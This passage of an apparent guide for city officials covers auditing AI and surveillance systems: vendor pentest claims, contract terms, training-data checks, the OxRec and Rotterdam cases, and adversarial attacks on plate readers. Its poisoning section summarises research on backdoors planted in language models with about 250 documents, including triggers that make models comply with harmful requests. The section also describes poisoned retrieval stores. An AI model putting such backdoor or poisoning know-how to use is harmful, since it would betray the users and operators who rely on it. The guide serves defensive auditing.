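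The test covered cameras, gunshot detectors, police software, phone apps, the cloud service and all of Flock's source code. The testers could see how the systems worked inside, so they could look for flaws that an outsider might take months to find. They checked the fixes afterwards, and customers can download both the full report and the report on the fixes, which is more than many vendors offer.

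Castaldo announces 36 issues, of which Flock has fixed 24 with independent confirmation. The list of issues by severity gives different totals.

| Severity | Issues listed | Fully fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| High | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 16 | 13 |
| Low | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the list | 28 | 25 |
| Totals announced | 36 | 24 |

Eight issues are missing from the list, and it includes one more fix than the announcement. Both differences may be harmless. The eight could be minor observations, which testers often add without a severity rating. The extra fix could be one that Flock has made but Bishop Fox has not confirmed, since Castaldo mentions independent verification for the critical and high issues but not in the entries for medium and low ones. A city can't tell from the summary whether either explanation is right. By the announced totals, 12 issues lack a confirmed fix, but only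 three are listed as open.

Two of those three are partly fixed. The other is that Flock's first-generation Falcon cameras run Android 8.1, a 2017 operating system that Google no longer patches. Flock considered replacing this hardware but decided it didn't need to. Castaldo's reasons are that Android is open source, Flock's engineers know this version and hardware well, and the company can write and install patches without waiting for an outside supplier. Flock has also installed a hardened version of the software and promises to keep issuing security patches as needed while the cameras remain in service.

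This can work, and it avoids the expense of replacing cameras. But the city depends on Flock's engineers to notice each new Android flaw, adapt the fix to an old version and keep doing so for years. "As needed" also lets Flock decide which flaws matter. A city should ask for the record of past patches, which would show whether the company has kept up.

The wording of the summary's reassurances also matters. The summary says older cameras store a limited number of images, but *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that hackers extracted 1.6 million from one stolen camera, although an expert quoted there said they had not breached the cloud network. Castaldo also writes that nobody outside Flock accessed customer data or systems "as a result of this testing", which doesn't rule out an intrusion unconnected with the test. *Flock now says it got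 hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026), a critical post on an independent blog, reports that Flock's lawyers described such an intrusion in a letter dated 25 September. The lawyers said someone had used an exposed access key to enter Flock's system and obtain confidential data, and van Pelt dates this to the weeks before the test began. Castaldo's statement and the lawyers' account can both be true, because a penetration test looks for ways into a system and may not reveal who has already used one.

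After obtaining the full report, a city should ask Flock:

- What are the eight issues missing from the severity list, and what has happened to each?
- Which fixes has Bishop Fox confirmed, and on what dates?
- How many of our cameras run Android 8.1, when did each last receive a security patch, and when will you retire them?
- What remains to be done on the two partly fixed issues, and by when? The summary says an outsider would first need access to Flock's internal environment. Did the exposed key provide that access?
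- Which software version is on each of our cameras now, and does it include the fixes?
- What did the testers have no time or permission to try? Did they test whether an altered plate could fool the image recognition, which the published scope does not mention?
- What intrusions have you discovered in the past two years, including any unconnected with this test?

A city that hasn't signed yet should ask for the same report under a confidentiality agreement, since Flock offers the download to customers.

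### Depending on one vendor

In March 2026 the city council of Berkeley, California, was due to consider buying drones, fixed cameras and a system for private video feeds. The seller was Flock, which already supplied the city's plate readers. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), from the city's civilian police oversight body, urged the council to delay its vote on the contract. The board warned that a single company would run all the police department's active surveillance. An outage, a breach or a change of policy at that company could affect every system at once.

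The board accepted that one platform would probably make police work easier. A single vendor can also be easier to scrutinise, because a small security team has one contract to read and one set of accounts to check. But the city's bargaining position worsens with each system it adds from that vendor. To switch, the police would have to retrain officers, replace hardware, move years of data and rewrite policies, so the vendor can raise prices or resist an audit with little risk of losing the customer. The board concluded that the city's leverage "is highest before signing".

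Berkeley had assessed the programs individually, and the board knew of no assessment of the combined system. That system would let an officer use one screen to identify a car by its plate, pull up nearby video and send a drone after it. An intruder who stole the officer's login might be able to do the same. If the example city buys a second product from its plate-reader company, it should repeat its triage and score the linked products as one system.

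### What to put in the contract

Each term below addresses one way a city can lose control of a system after buying it. The time limits are starting points for negotiation.

| Term | Purpose | Details to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test | Lets the city check the vendor's claims and gives its testers legal permission | Who may test, how often, and whether other cities may see the results |
| Patch deadlines | Limits how long a known weakness stays open | 7 days for critical flaws, 30 for high and 90 for medium, with exceptions only if the city agrees in writing |
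| Breach notice | Gives the city time to protect residents | 48 hours from first suspicion, including breaches at suppliers |
| Notice of model changes | Keeps earlier tests from becoming out of date unnoticed | 30 days to test a new model, and new features off until the city turns them on |
| Limits on data use | Stops the vendor from using residents' records for its own purposes | No training or product development without written consent |
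| Limits on subcontractors | Shows who else holds city data | A current list, the same duties for each company, and a right to object to new ones |
| Deletion and exit | Lets the city leave without losing its records or leaving copies behind | A usable export, deletion of back-ups with written confirmation, and a right to leave without proving fault |

The patch exception matters in cases like the Android cameras. Flock weighed the cost of new hardware against the risk and chose to keep the old cameras, but the police departments and residents whose data passes through them bear part of that risk. Under the term in the table, the vendor would have to give the city its reasons, and the city could accept them, ask for a retirement date or remove the cameras.

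The Berkeley Police Accountability Board found that Flock's proposed contract let the company make any upgrade it considered necessary to stay competitive, without the city's consent. The board linked the same power to events in Mountain View, California, where police discovered that a statewide search feature had been active on 29 of their 30 cameras. Eslami and colleagues recommend contract language that requires vendors to disclose new AI features and lets cities opt out of them. For the example city's chatbot, the contractor can't promise 30 days' notice unless the model's developer gives it at least as much. The city should ask to see the developer's terms before relying on that promise.

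Data-use clauses need close reading even when the contract says that the city owns its data. Flock's contract said so, and barred the company from selling or sharing the data except as the agreement allowed. But a later section gave Flock a permanent licence to use "anonymized" data for its own products, even after the contract ended. The board objected that plate scans with times and places are easy to trace to individuals. Even without the plate number, a record of a car leaving the same house every morning and parking at the same clinic would probably identify the driver. A ban on training models with the data has to apply from the first day, because deleting the records later won't undo the training.

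These promises give a city little protection if the vendor would owe little for breaking them. The contract capped Flock's total liability at the previous 12 months' fees, which the board put at roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per program. At a dollar a letter, a city of 300,000 people would spend $300,000 writing to every resident after a breach, before paying for lawyers or investigators. The board asked for a higher liability cap for breaches and unauthorised access, and for minimum penalties not subject to the cap.

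The contract would also have let Berkeley leave only if Flock became insolvent, went out of business, or committed a material breach and failed to correct it within 30 days, and it did not define a material breach. Flock could end the agreement if a scandal in Berkeley might harm the company's reputation, and could transfer it to a buyer of its business without asking the city. The board requested nine amendments, including a right to leave on reasonable notice and deletion of all city data afterwards, even if anonymised. The board is an oversight body arguing for restrictions, and it received the contract less than 27 hours before its meeting, but most of its objections concern numbered sections that the city's lawyers could check.

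Cities can base these terms on published examples. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* page lists model clauses from the EU, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, among others. The California Judicial Branch's *GenAI Contract Provisions* offers sample wording for generative AI and warns that each contract may need changes. IEEE (2025), an association of engineers, sells a 177-page standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025, for $172. It covers steps from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. This makes it useful to a procurement office designing its whole process, but following it would not show that a particular product is secure.

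### When the vendor refuses

A city that insists on every term may end up with no bidders. Johnson and colleagues studied a city that required officials to make a reasonable effort to ensure that their AI did not violate intellectual property law. One vendor replied that this requirement ruled it out, and the department's leader wondered whether the city's standards were too high or the technology too risky. The answer depends on the system: the example city might accept weaker terms for a tool that drafts newsletters, but it has little reason to do so for one that handles plate records.

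Vendors sometimes give way. Oakland approved its Flock contract only after significant amendments, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. Vendors also find it harder to play cities off against each other when the cities ask for the same clauses, and some of the coalition members Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to use the coalition's template for this reason. A city that wants to piggyback on a state contract could ask the state to add the missing terms at the next renewal.

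Renewal also gives a city another chance to negotiate alone. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) reports that San Francisco's Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, after other Bay Area cities have left theirs. If the example city's camera company refuses to include a right to leave early, the city can sign for one year instead of five and decline automatic renewal. It may pay more per camera, but it can leave after 12 months without proving that the vendor did anything wrong.

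## Checking the data a system learns from and looks up

The example city can check its risk score's training data without the vendor's help, because it still has the 10,000 past benefit claims used to train the model. Each row in the training file is a claim, and each column is a field, such as rent or household size. One column, the label, records whether investigators found a violation of the benefit rules. Someone comfortable with spreadsheets can check most of this file without knowing how the model works.

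### Going through the training file

The auditor should start by finding out who enters each field, from which document, and at what point in the case. Timing matters because a field filled in after the decision can reveal the outcome. If staff fill in "repayment plan" only after they have found a violation, the model will learn that claims with a repayment plan are violations. It will do very well on past claims and badly on new ones, where the field is always empty.

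The next check is whether the data is complete. Some programs store a missing number as 0, so a household whose income nobody recorded looks like a household with no income. Missing rows are harder to spot than missing values, but comparing the export's monthly totals with the benefits database will show whether it left out, say, all the claims that arrived on paper.

The age of the claims matters because rules change. If the city raised its income limit in 2022, some earlier violations would be legal today, but the model still learns from them. Duplicates appear when a family moves or a caseworker reopens a file, and they give some households extra weight. They can also make the model look better than it is. Developers normally set some claims aside to test the model, and if a copy of a test claim remains in the training data, the model has already been trained on the answer.

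The auditor then needs to find out what the label "violation" means. It might cover deliberate fraud, a late form and a mistake by the office itself. If two investigators separately label the same 50 old files and often disagree, the labels the model learned from are closer to opinion than fact. The past cases should also resemble current claimants, but they may not, because investigators chose whom to check. The auditor should therefore compare the two groups by age, household, district and language.

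Finally, the auditor recalculates a sample of outputs from the written formula and compares them with what the live system displays. If the model is too large for this, someone other than its builder can run the same claims through a saved copy on another computer. Running each claim twice can also reveal inconsistent results. The research organisation TNO found that a welfare algorithm in the Dutch municipality of Nissewaard gave different results for the same input. The municipality stopped using it, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

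### When a few wrong labels matter

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 past claims are true violations and that investigators recorded all of them. The other 9,500 are clean, but staff wrongly recorded 2 percent of these as violations, perhaps by ticking the wrong box. That adds 190 false violations, for a total of 690 recorded violations. More than 98 percent of all the labels are correct, but 28 percent of the claims from which the model learns what a violation looks like are not violations.

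This happens because clean claims outnumber violations by 19 to 1. If 2,100 of the claims were true violations, the same 2 percent error rate would produce 158 false labels out of 2,258, or 7 percent. An error rate therefore means little unless the auditor knows how common violations are.

It also affects how to draw a sample. An auditor who rereads 100 claims from the whole file will find about two wrong labels and may decide the data are fine. Rereading 100 of the 690 recorded violations would turn up about 28 wrong labels. The auditor should sample the clean claims separately, because real investigators, unlike those in the example, also miss violations.

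False labels do the most damage when they cluster. False labels that are spread evenly mainly make the model less accurate, but if most come from one team that treated late translations of documents as violations, the model will learn to send investigators to families who need translations.

### Seven years of wrong sums

The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a formula developed at the University of Oxford, to estimate whether suspects and convicted people would reoffend within one or two years. Staff applied it about 44,000 times a year and included the result in their reports to prosecutors and judges. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), found that the service's software had calculated the formula incorrectly since its introduction in 2018. The inspectorate reported its first findings to the service's directors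 in July 2025.

The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison, so it set the risk too low for the first group and too high for the second. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571 when calculating general reoffending. A third error classed prisoners held for less than six months as non-prisoners, but because of the swap they still got the right formula. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong one, which is a good reason to repeat the recalculation after every repair.

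Other problems came from the data and how the service adapted the tool. The weights came from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also applied them to people who had not been convicted. The Dutch definitions differed from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 fields. For example, the Swedish version defined a job as at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. The software had no field for severe mental illness, such as psychosis, and treated everyone as if they had no such illness.

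| Error | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Recalculate one prisoner and one non-prisoner by hand |
| Wrong weight for drug problems | Recalculate someone with a drug problem and compare the exact result |
| Short-term prisoners in the wrong group | Look at which group the software assigns, since the final score looks right |
| No field for severe mental illness | Compare the input screen with the developer's list of fields |
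| Changed definitions | Put the original and local definitions side by side |
| Old data from Swedish prisons | Compare the dates and people in the training data with current cases |

The formula and its weights were public, so recalculating a handful of cases would have exposed the most serious error, the swap. The wrong drug weight is harder to notice. By a rough calculation, it would lower a risk of 40 percent to about 38 percent, so the recalculated scores have to be compared exactly with the system's. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the faults.

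Staff were unlikely to notice them either, because they couldn't see the weights and often never learned whether a person had reoffended. A training podcast also told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. In 2023 and 2024 their final assessments agreed with OxRec in 78 percent of cases, but nobody can tell how often they would have reached the same view without it.

The inspectorate estimated the effect by running the correct and faulty calculations on all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. The risk category for general reoffending differed in 21 percent of them, and was too low about twice as often as too high. The category for violent reoffending differed in 6 percent. The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), describes this as misjudged risk in about a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl's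 *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system was wrong 20 percent of the time. But the simulation counted every combination once, regardless of how common it is among real people, so the share of real cases affected could be higher or lower. Rescoring past cases from their saved answers would give a better estimate.

Even that wouldn't show how the errors affected sentences. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary told parliament that nobody can reconstruct what staff would have advised with correct scores. The service fixed the swap in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. It plans to bring the tool back after fully checking the software. It is also investigating whether the fields for neighbourhood and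 income lead to discrimination, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026).

The service had not regarded OxRec as AI, because the tool does not keep learning, but the inspectorate disagreed. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. A city can check a tool's arithmetic before deciding whether the tool counts as AI.

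### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year, sometimes with home visits. The consultancy Accenture had helped build the model. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* later obtained the model and reconstructed how it scored people, as Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

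The model had learned from records of people the city had already investigated. Some had been selected at random, others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at a particular group. About half the people in the training data had a violation on record, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative dataset would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score nearly three times as much as the next most influential field. A count by age group would have revealed the shortage of young people before training.

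The 315 fields included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 measures of language. One field recorded the language a person spoke as a number. Many people had the code 0, whose meaning the city admitted it did not know, and the model put a disproportionate number of them in its high-risk group. Reviewers who asked where each field came from would have come across that problem too.

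To test the effect of a characteristic, the journalists copied the training data, changed only that characteristic for everyone, and scored both versions with the model. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often when their Dutch was poor as when it was good, and women 1.25 times as often as men. A city needs little more than its own model and the training file to run the same test.

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The tests are good evidence that language and gender changed the scores. But they can't show whether the model was wrong more often about some groups, because Rotterdam did not release the labels. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that the training data did not represent all recipients.

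Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model only 50 percent better than random selection at finding violations. If random checks find violations in 21 out of 100 cases, the model would find about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated although they had broken no rule. The code also included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city never ran the test, as Lighthouse Reports noted when it examined Amsterdam's later attempt at an unbiased welfare model.

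Rotterdam's own auditors had warned about bias before the journalists received the model. *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), a 2021 report by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the ethics of the city's algorithms. It concluded that fields such as low literacy could bring in ethnic background indirectly, according to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2021). The city's executive accepted all the report's recommendations, and Rotterdam suspended the model that year. The court's follow-up report was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

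### How personal data get out

Rotterdam refused to give the journalists its training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts of how the values in each field were distributed. The charts came in a web file whose code contained real rows of the training data. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) also describes this accidental release.

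The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but a record with hundreds of facts about one person, including how many days they had lived at their address, might let a neighbour or former partner recognise them. The city confirmed the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists had moved the file to a secure location and decided to delete it after publication. Braun and colleagues traced the exposure to the charts and report no similar leak from the model file. But some statistical software saves a copy of the training data inside the model, so a city should inspect both the charts and the model file before releasing either.

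A model can also reveal personal data to someone who can only ask it questions. A language model trained on case notes may have memorised passages, especially ones that occur many times, and may reproduce them in an answer. Other models can reveal whether a particular person was in the training data, because they tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. If the data cover only people whom the city investigated for fraud, a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

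The city can test for this by adding a few invented records before training and then checking whether the model reproduces or recognises them. If it does, it may reveal real records too. A clean result is weaker evidence that real records are safe. The city can reduce the risk by removing duplicates, leaving out names and identity numbers, and showing caseworkers a position in the queue rather than an exact score.

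The example city's chatbot is more likely to leak data from its retrieval store than from its model. If someone uploads a planning objection that includes a resident's phone number, the chatbot can quote the number to anyone who asks. Staff should therefore search documents for personal details before adding the documents to the store.

### Poisoned training data

The errors described so far were accidental. In data poisoning, an attacker introduces similar errors on purpose and can choose where to put them. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data. For large models, that would require an enormous number of documents, so the attack looked impractical.

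Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and generally gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They repeated every set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

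The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. A backdoor that switched the model from English to German gave similar results, although further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

Their third experiment is closer to what a city might do. It used fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on the customer's own examples. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models still behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the backdoor.

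A city therefore shouldn't treat a large training set as protection. But the study does not show that anyone can poison a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages, because its backdoors were fairly simple and its largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that developers add later, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

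The figure of 250 also doesn't apply to the risk score, which learns from rows of claims rather than text, but a small change could still matter there. Suppose 40 past claims came through one letting agent and 30 were violations. Someone with access to the export changes 25 of the 30 violation labels to "clean". If the model's inputs include which agent handled a claim, it may learn that this agent's claims are safe. The change affects only 0.25 percent of the file, and the model's overall accuracy would hardly change.

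### Poisoned retrieval stores

An attacker can poison a retrieval store without training the model. The chatbot draws each answer from the few passages that best match the question, so one false passage about the deadline for a benefit appeal can affect every answer on that subject, even if the store holds many accurate documents on other subjects. An old form that someone forgot to remove can have the same effect, and the same checks will find both. Documents that carry hidden instructions need separate tests.

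The city can ask each department for a few common questions with their correct answers, perhaps 50 in all, and put the questions to the chatbot after every update to its document store. The tester should record whether each answer was right and which documents the chatbot used. If an answer changes when the relevant policy hasn't, someone should check the documents behind it.

A poisoned store is much easier to repair than a poisoned model, because staff can remove the document. They should then ask the chatbot the question again, since its search program may still have a copy of the deleted text.

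### Who can write to each source

For every source, the auditor should ask who could change its contents, including people who have no account with the city.

| Source | Who can write to it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | Caseworkers, investigators and whoever handles the export | Whether the training file matches the database |
| City web pages and forms | Six editors, and anyone who obtains one of their passwords | Whether a second person approves changes to deadlines, amounts and contact details |
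| Council papers | Clerks, and residents or firms whose letters the clerks attach | Whether the attachments belong in the store |
| Saved chats, if the contractor trains on them | Anyone who uses the chatbot | Whether someone reviews them first |
| The rented model's original training data | Potentially anyone who publishes on the open web | How the developer filters it |

A resident's objection to a planning application may become part of the chatbot's source material through council papers. This risk is easy to overlook because the clerks' office publishes the papers. The open web gives outsiders even more opportunity to influence the text a system uses. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text that language models take from Wikipedia.

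A provenance record shows where each file came from, who added it and when. It should also include a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so staff can tell whether the file is still the one they approved. The city should keep the exact training file for every version of the risk score. Without it, an auditor can't tell what the model learned from, and the consultancy can't remove bad records and retrain.

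Restricted editing means that only the people who maintain a source can change it, and that nobody approves their own changes. Six editors may be reasonable for the chatbot's store if each handles a different subject, but not if four of them have moved to other jobs. Version history records each change and lets staff restore an earlier text, but it is little use against an insider if editors can delete it.

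The city should also compare its working data with a trusted copy, kept under an account that the usual editors and the vendor can't use. It should compare every row of the training file. If someone has altered 25 of 10,000 rows, a random sample of 100 has only about a 22 percent chance of including any of them, while a computer can compare all 10,000 in seconds. The comparison can't detect false findings that investigators entered in the original records, because both copies will contain them. To find those, someone has to reopen a sample of old cases and check the evidence.

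## Testing cameras and classifiers against altered inputs

A model trained on good data can still give a wrong answer when someone alters its input. A driver can change how a licence plate looks to a camera, and a claimant can change an answer on a form. Security researchers call this evasion. The attacker leaves the model and its training data alone, so checking the training data won't reveal the weakness. The city has to test the system with altered inputs.

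### The evasion problem

Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the correct output. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e

For a plate reader, x is the photograph, which a computer stores as a list of brightness values, and y is the number on the plate. The change d is another list of the same length, showing how much lighter or darker each point gets. The bars around d stand for its size, and e is the largest size the tester allows. Without this limit the test would be pointless, because covering the plate would defeat any reader.

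If "size" means the largest change at any one point, and e is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no point changes by more than about 3 percent of the scale, and most people would see no difference. The tester can also limit the area, so that points inside a small patch may change completely while the rest of the picture stays the same. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as another driver's number, has a harder task, because the output must equal that number, not just differ from y.

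On a benefit form, x is the set of answers, and a numerical limit makes less sense. A missing birth certificate would expose a small change, such as claiming three children instead of two, but the office may have no way to check a bigger one, such as changing "lives with a partner" to "lives alone". Here e works better as a rule about which answers a claimant could change without contradicting a document the office can obtain.

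In digital experiments, researchers edit the photograph after the camera has taken it. A driver normally can't do that and has to alter a physical object. The same alteration must work from many distances and angles, in sun, rain and headlights. If x is now the object and T is one combination of viewing conditions, f(T(x + d)) has to be wrong for most of the combinations the car will meet. Printing also shifts colours, and fine detail disappears at a distance, so an alteration that worked digitally may fail on a road.

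### What recent experiments found

*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) tested fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, against a printed pattern that left the plate uncovered. The researchers assumed the attacker had a copy of the model. The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI tools wrote all the code. The researchers photographed one car from up to 50 feet away, at many angles, in sunlight, at dusk, under dim street lighting and at night with a flash.

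The pattern cut correct reads by 49.2 percent overall and by 60 percent in full sun. These falls are relative to the reader's normal performance, so a reader that usually gets 90 of 100 photographs right would get about 46. The reader was less accurate at a distance even without the pattern, but the pattern's effect depended little on the camera's position and much more on the light. With a flash at night, the pattern raised correct reads by 35 percent, so a test done only at night would have missed the weakness.

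Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a printed patch using only the similarity scores from a face-recognition model called ArcFace, then filmed ten volunteers wearing it. The patch worked even better against FaceNet, a model they had not used to design it. Part of that success came from covering some of the face, since a plain grey rectangle defeated FaceNet in 16 to 24 percent of cases in the digital test, compared with about 2 percent for ArcFace.

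In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a 19th-century stage illusion to overlay one face with another. They report high rates of impersonation against five open-source face matchers, without access to any of them. But they photographed faces on a laptop screen. They argue that living people would give the same result, but did not test this.

Cities maintain traffic signs and may run buses with driver assistance, so attacks on sign recognition concern them. Many of the sign attacks listed in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) assume full knowledge of the model, which an outsider rarely has for a commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues assumed no such knowledge in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They reproduced three published attacks and tried to hide stop signs and speed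 limit signs from four popular car models, testing each of 30 combinations three times.

| System | What the attacker could see | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast-alpr plate reader | The whole model | 72.5% fewer correct reads; 15.9% read as the attacker's chosen number | 49.2% fewer correct reads; 13.8% read as the chosen number |
| ArcFace face recognition | Similarity scores | 69–81% of attempts avoided a match | Wrong person in 63–72% of video frames |
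| FaceNet face recognition | Nothing | 86–87% of attempts avoided a match | Wrong person in 92–99% of video frames |
| Sign recognition in four car models | Nothing | Not tested | 2 of 30 combinations worked |

The two successful combinations both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car, and they worked in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent. A city therefore can't assume that a published attack will work on its equipment, or that a low average means its own model is safe.

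### From the laboratory to the street

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the drop is that three of the four cars remembered a sign after detecting it, even when it had been out of sight for a minute. An alteration meant to hide a sign from such a car must work at every moment of the approach, while one meant to make a false sign appear needs to work only once.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. An alteration that hides the sign 90 percent of the time on each chance will hide it for the whole approach only 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). An alteration that creates a false sign 10 percent of the time on each chance will succeed at least once in 65 percent of approaches. Plate readers may behave similarly if they take several photographs of each passing car. The city should ask the vendor how the system combines these photographs,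 and should test the alerts that officers receive as well as the model's output for a single photograph.

A 2026 demonstration came closer to a working city system. At the Def Con security conference in August, Bill Swearingen presented computer-generated patterns that he said had worked against a Flock camera and 11 open-source detectors, according to TechSpot. Carscoops (2026) reports that in the video that followed, the camera still detected a car with a patterned body and missed it only after the team had covered the windows too. A commercial camera can therefore miss a vehicle, but few drivers would accept a conspicuous car with blocked windows.

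Known failures in live systems mostly have more ordinary causes than altered inputs. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) reports at least 27 wrongful stops and similar cases since 2018. The institute, which represents residents suing over plate readers, attributes about a third to machine error, such as confusing 0 with O or 2 with 7, and the rest to people. Its list has since grown to 37 entries, none of which describes a plate altered to fool the software. This is weak evidence that drivers don't try it, because a successful evasion produces no alert or news story.

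The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which thieves put plates from inconspicuous cars on stolen ones. The camera then reads every character correctly, so a model that resists altered images does not prevent this.

### Gaming a risk score

In the example city's benefits office, an altered input is a false answer that someone gives because it lowers the risk score. A true answer worded to avoid delays doesn't count. Someone who files many claims, such as the dishonest landlord with his invented tenants, a letting agent or a paid form-filling service, may find a false answer that works after only a few dozen claims.

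Suppose the office checks 10 percent of claims, and an agent has filed 60 with the answer "lives alone", none of which was checked. If that answer had no connection with the checks, the chance of this would be 0.9 to the power of 60, or about 0.2 percent. The agent can reasonably conclude that the answer makes a check less likely.

The auditor can look for such answers before an agent finds them. The auditor takes, say, 200 past claims that contained violations and scored high enough for a check, changes only one answer in each, and runs the model again. If changing the answer to "lives alone" moves 70 of the 200 below the cut-off, that one false answer would have let 35 percent of these violations go unchecked. The auditor should repeat the test with pairs of related answers, such as household size and number of bedrooms.

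An answer is most open to gaming if it changes the score a lot and nobody verifies it. The city can check it against another record, give it less weight or remove it from the model. Removing it may make the model less accurate for honest claimants. It also helps to check some low-scoring claims at random, so that no answer guarantees a claim will go unchecked.

### A test plan

The tester should change one thing at a time, starting with normal inputs. Otherwise a failure caused by rain may look like a successful attack.

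| Stage | Plate reader | Benefit risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | Clean plates in daylight, at normal speeds | Past claims exactly as filed |
| Ordinary disturbance | Dirt, rain, glare, darkness and plate frames | Typing errors, blanks and unusual formats |
| Deliberate alteration | Test items that specialists make, on a closed site | False answers that a claimant could plausibly give |
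| Consequences | What officers do after each wrong read, and which wanted cars they miss | Which families wait for money, and which violations pass |

Testers should record the plate reader's wrong numbers separately from the plates it failed to read. A missed plate may let a thief pass, while a wrong number can send police after an innocent driver. The grey rectangle showed why each deliberate alteration needs a harmless comparison, such as a blank sticker of the same size. The report should state what the testers knew about the model, which version they tested and what share of attempts succeeded.

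The city needs legal advice before anyone drives an altered car on a public road. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their pattern is legal in Texas, but Carscoops reports that drivers could go to jail under a Florida law for using a decal that confuses plate readers, even if people can still read the plate. Testers should also keep the test items locked away and leave the designs out of any public report.

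A small field test can show whether dirt is a problem, but it can't establish that false matches are rare. If a test produces no false matches in n reads, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reads without one. It is easier to have staff check every alert the live system produces over a few days and compare a sample of recorded video with the plate numbers to find the cars it missed.

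### When half the alerts are wrong

Suppose the example city's cameras read 1,000,000 plates in a day. Police want 100 of these cars, and the system flags 95 of them. It also wrongly matches 1 in every 10,000 of the other plates to the list of wanted cars. Even this low error rate produces about 100 false alerts (999,900 ÷ 10,000). Officers therefore receive about 195 alerts, and about 51 percent are wrong, because the other cars outnumber the wanted ones by nearly 10,000 to 1.

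| False matches among other cars | False alerts a day | All alerts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,095 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 195 | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 105 | 10% |

A false match is much rarer than a misread, since most misread plate numbers aren't on the alert list. The Institute for Justice quotes Flock's claim that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates, and calculates that they must make over a billion inaccurate readings a month. Some of the other seven in every 100 may be plates the camera never read, which wouldn't cause an alert. A city therefore can't use the 93 percent figure to work out how many of its alerts are wrong.

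A city can count the misreads among its camera alerts. In California, the Roseville Police Department reports that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, or 71 percent, were misreads. That rate is worse than the one in the example, although the department says none of the misreads led to a stop or arrest. The count doesn't show how many wanted cars the cameras missed.

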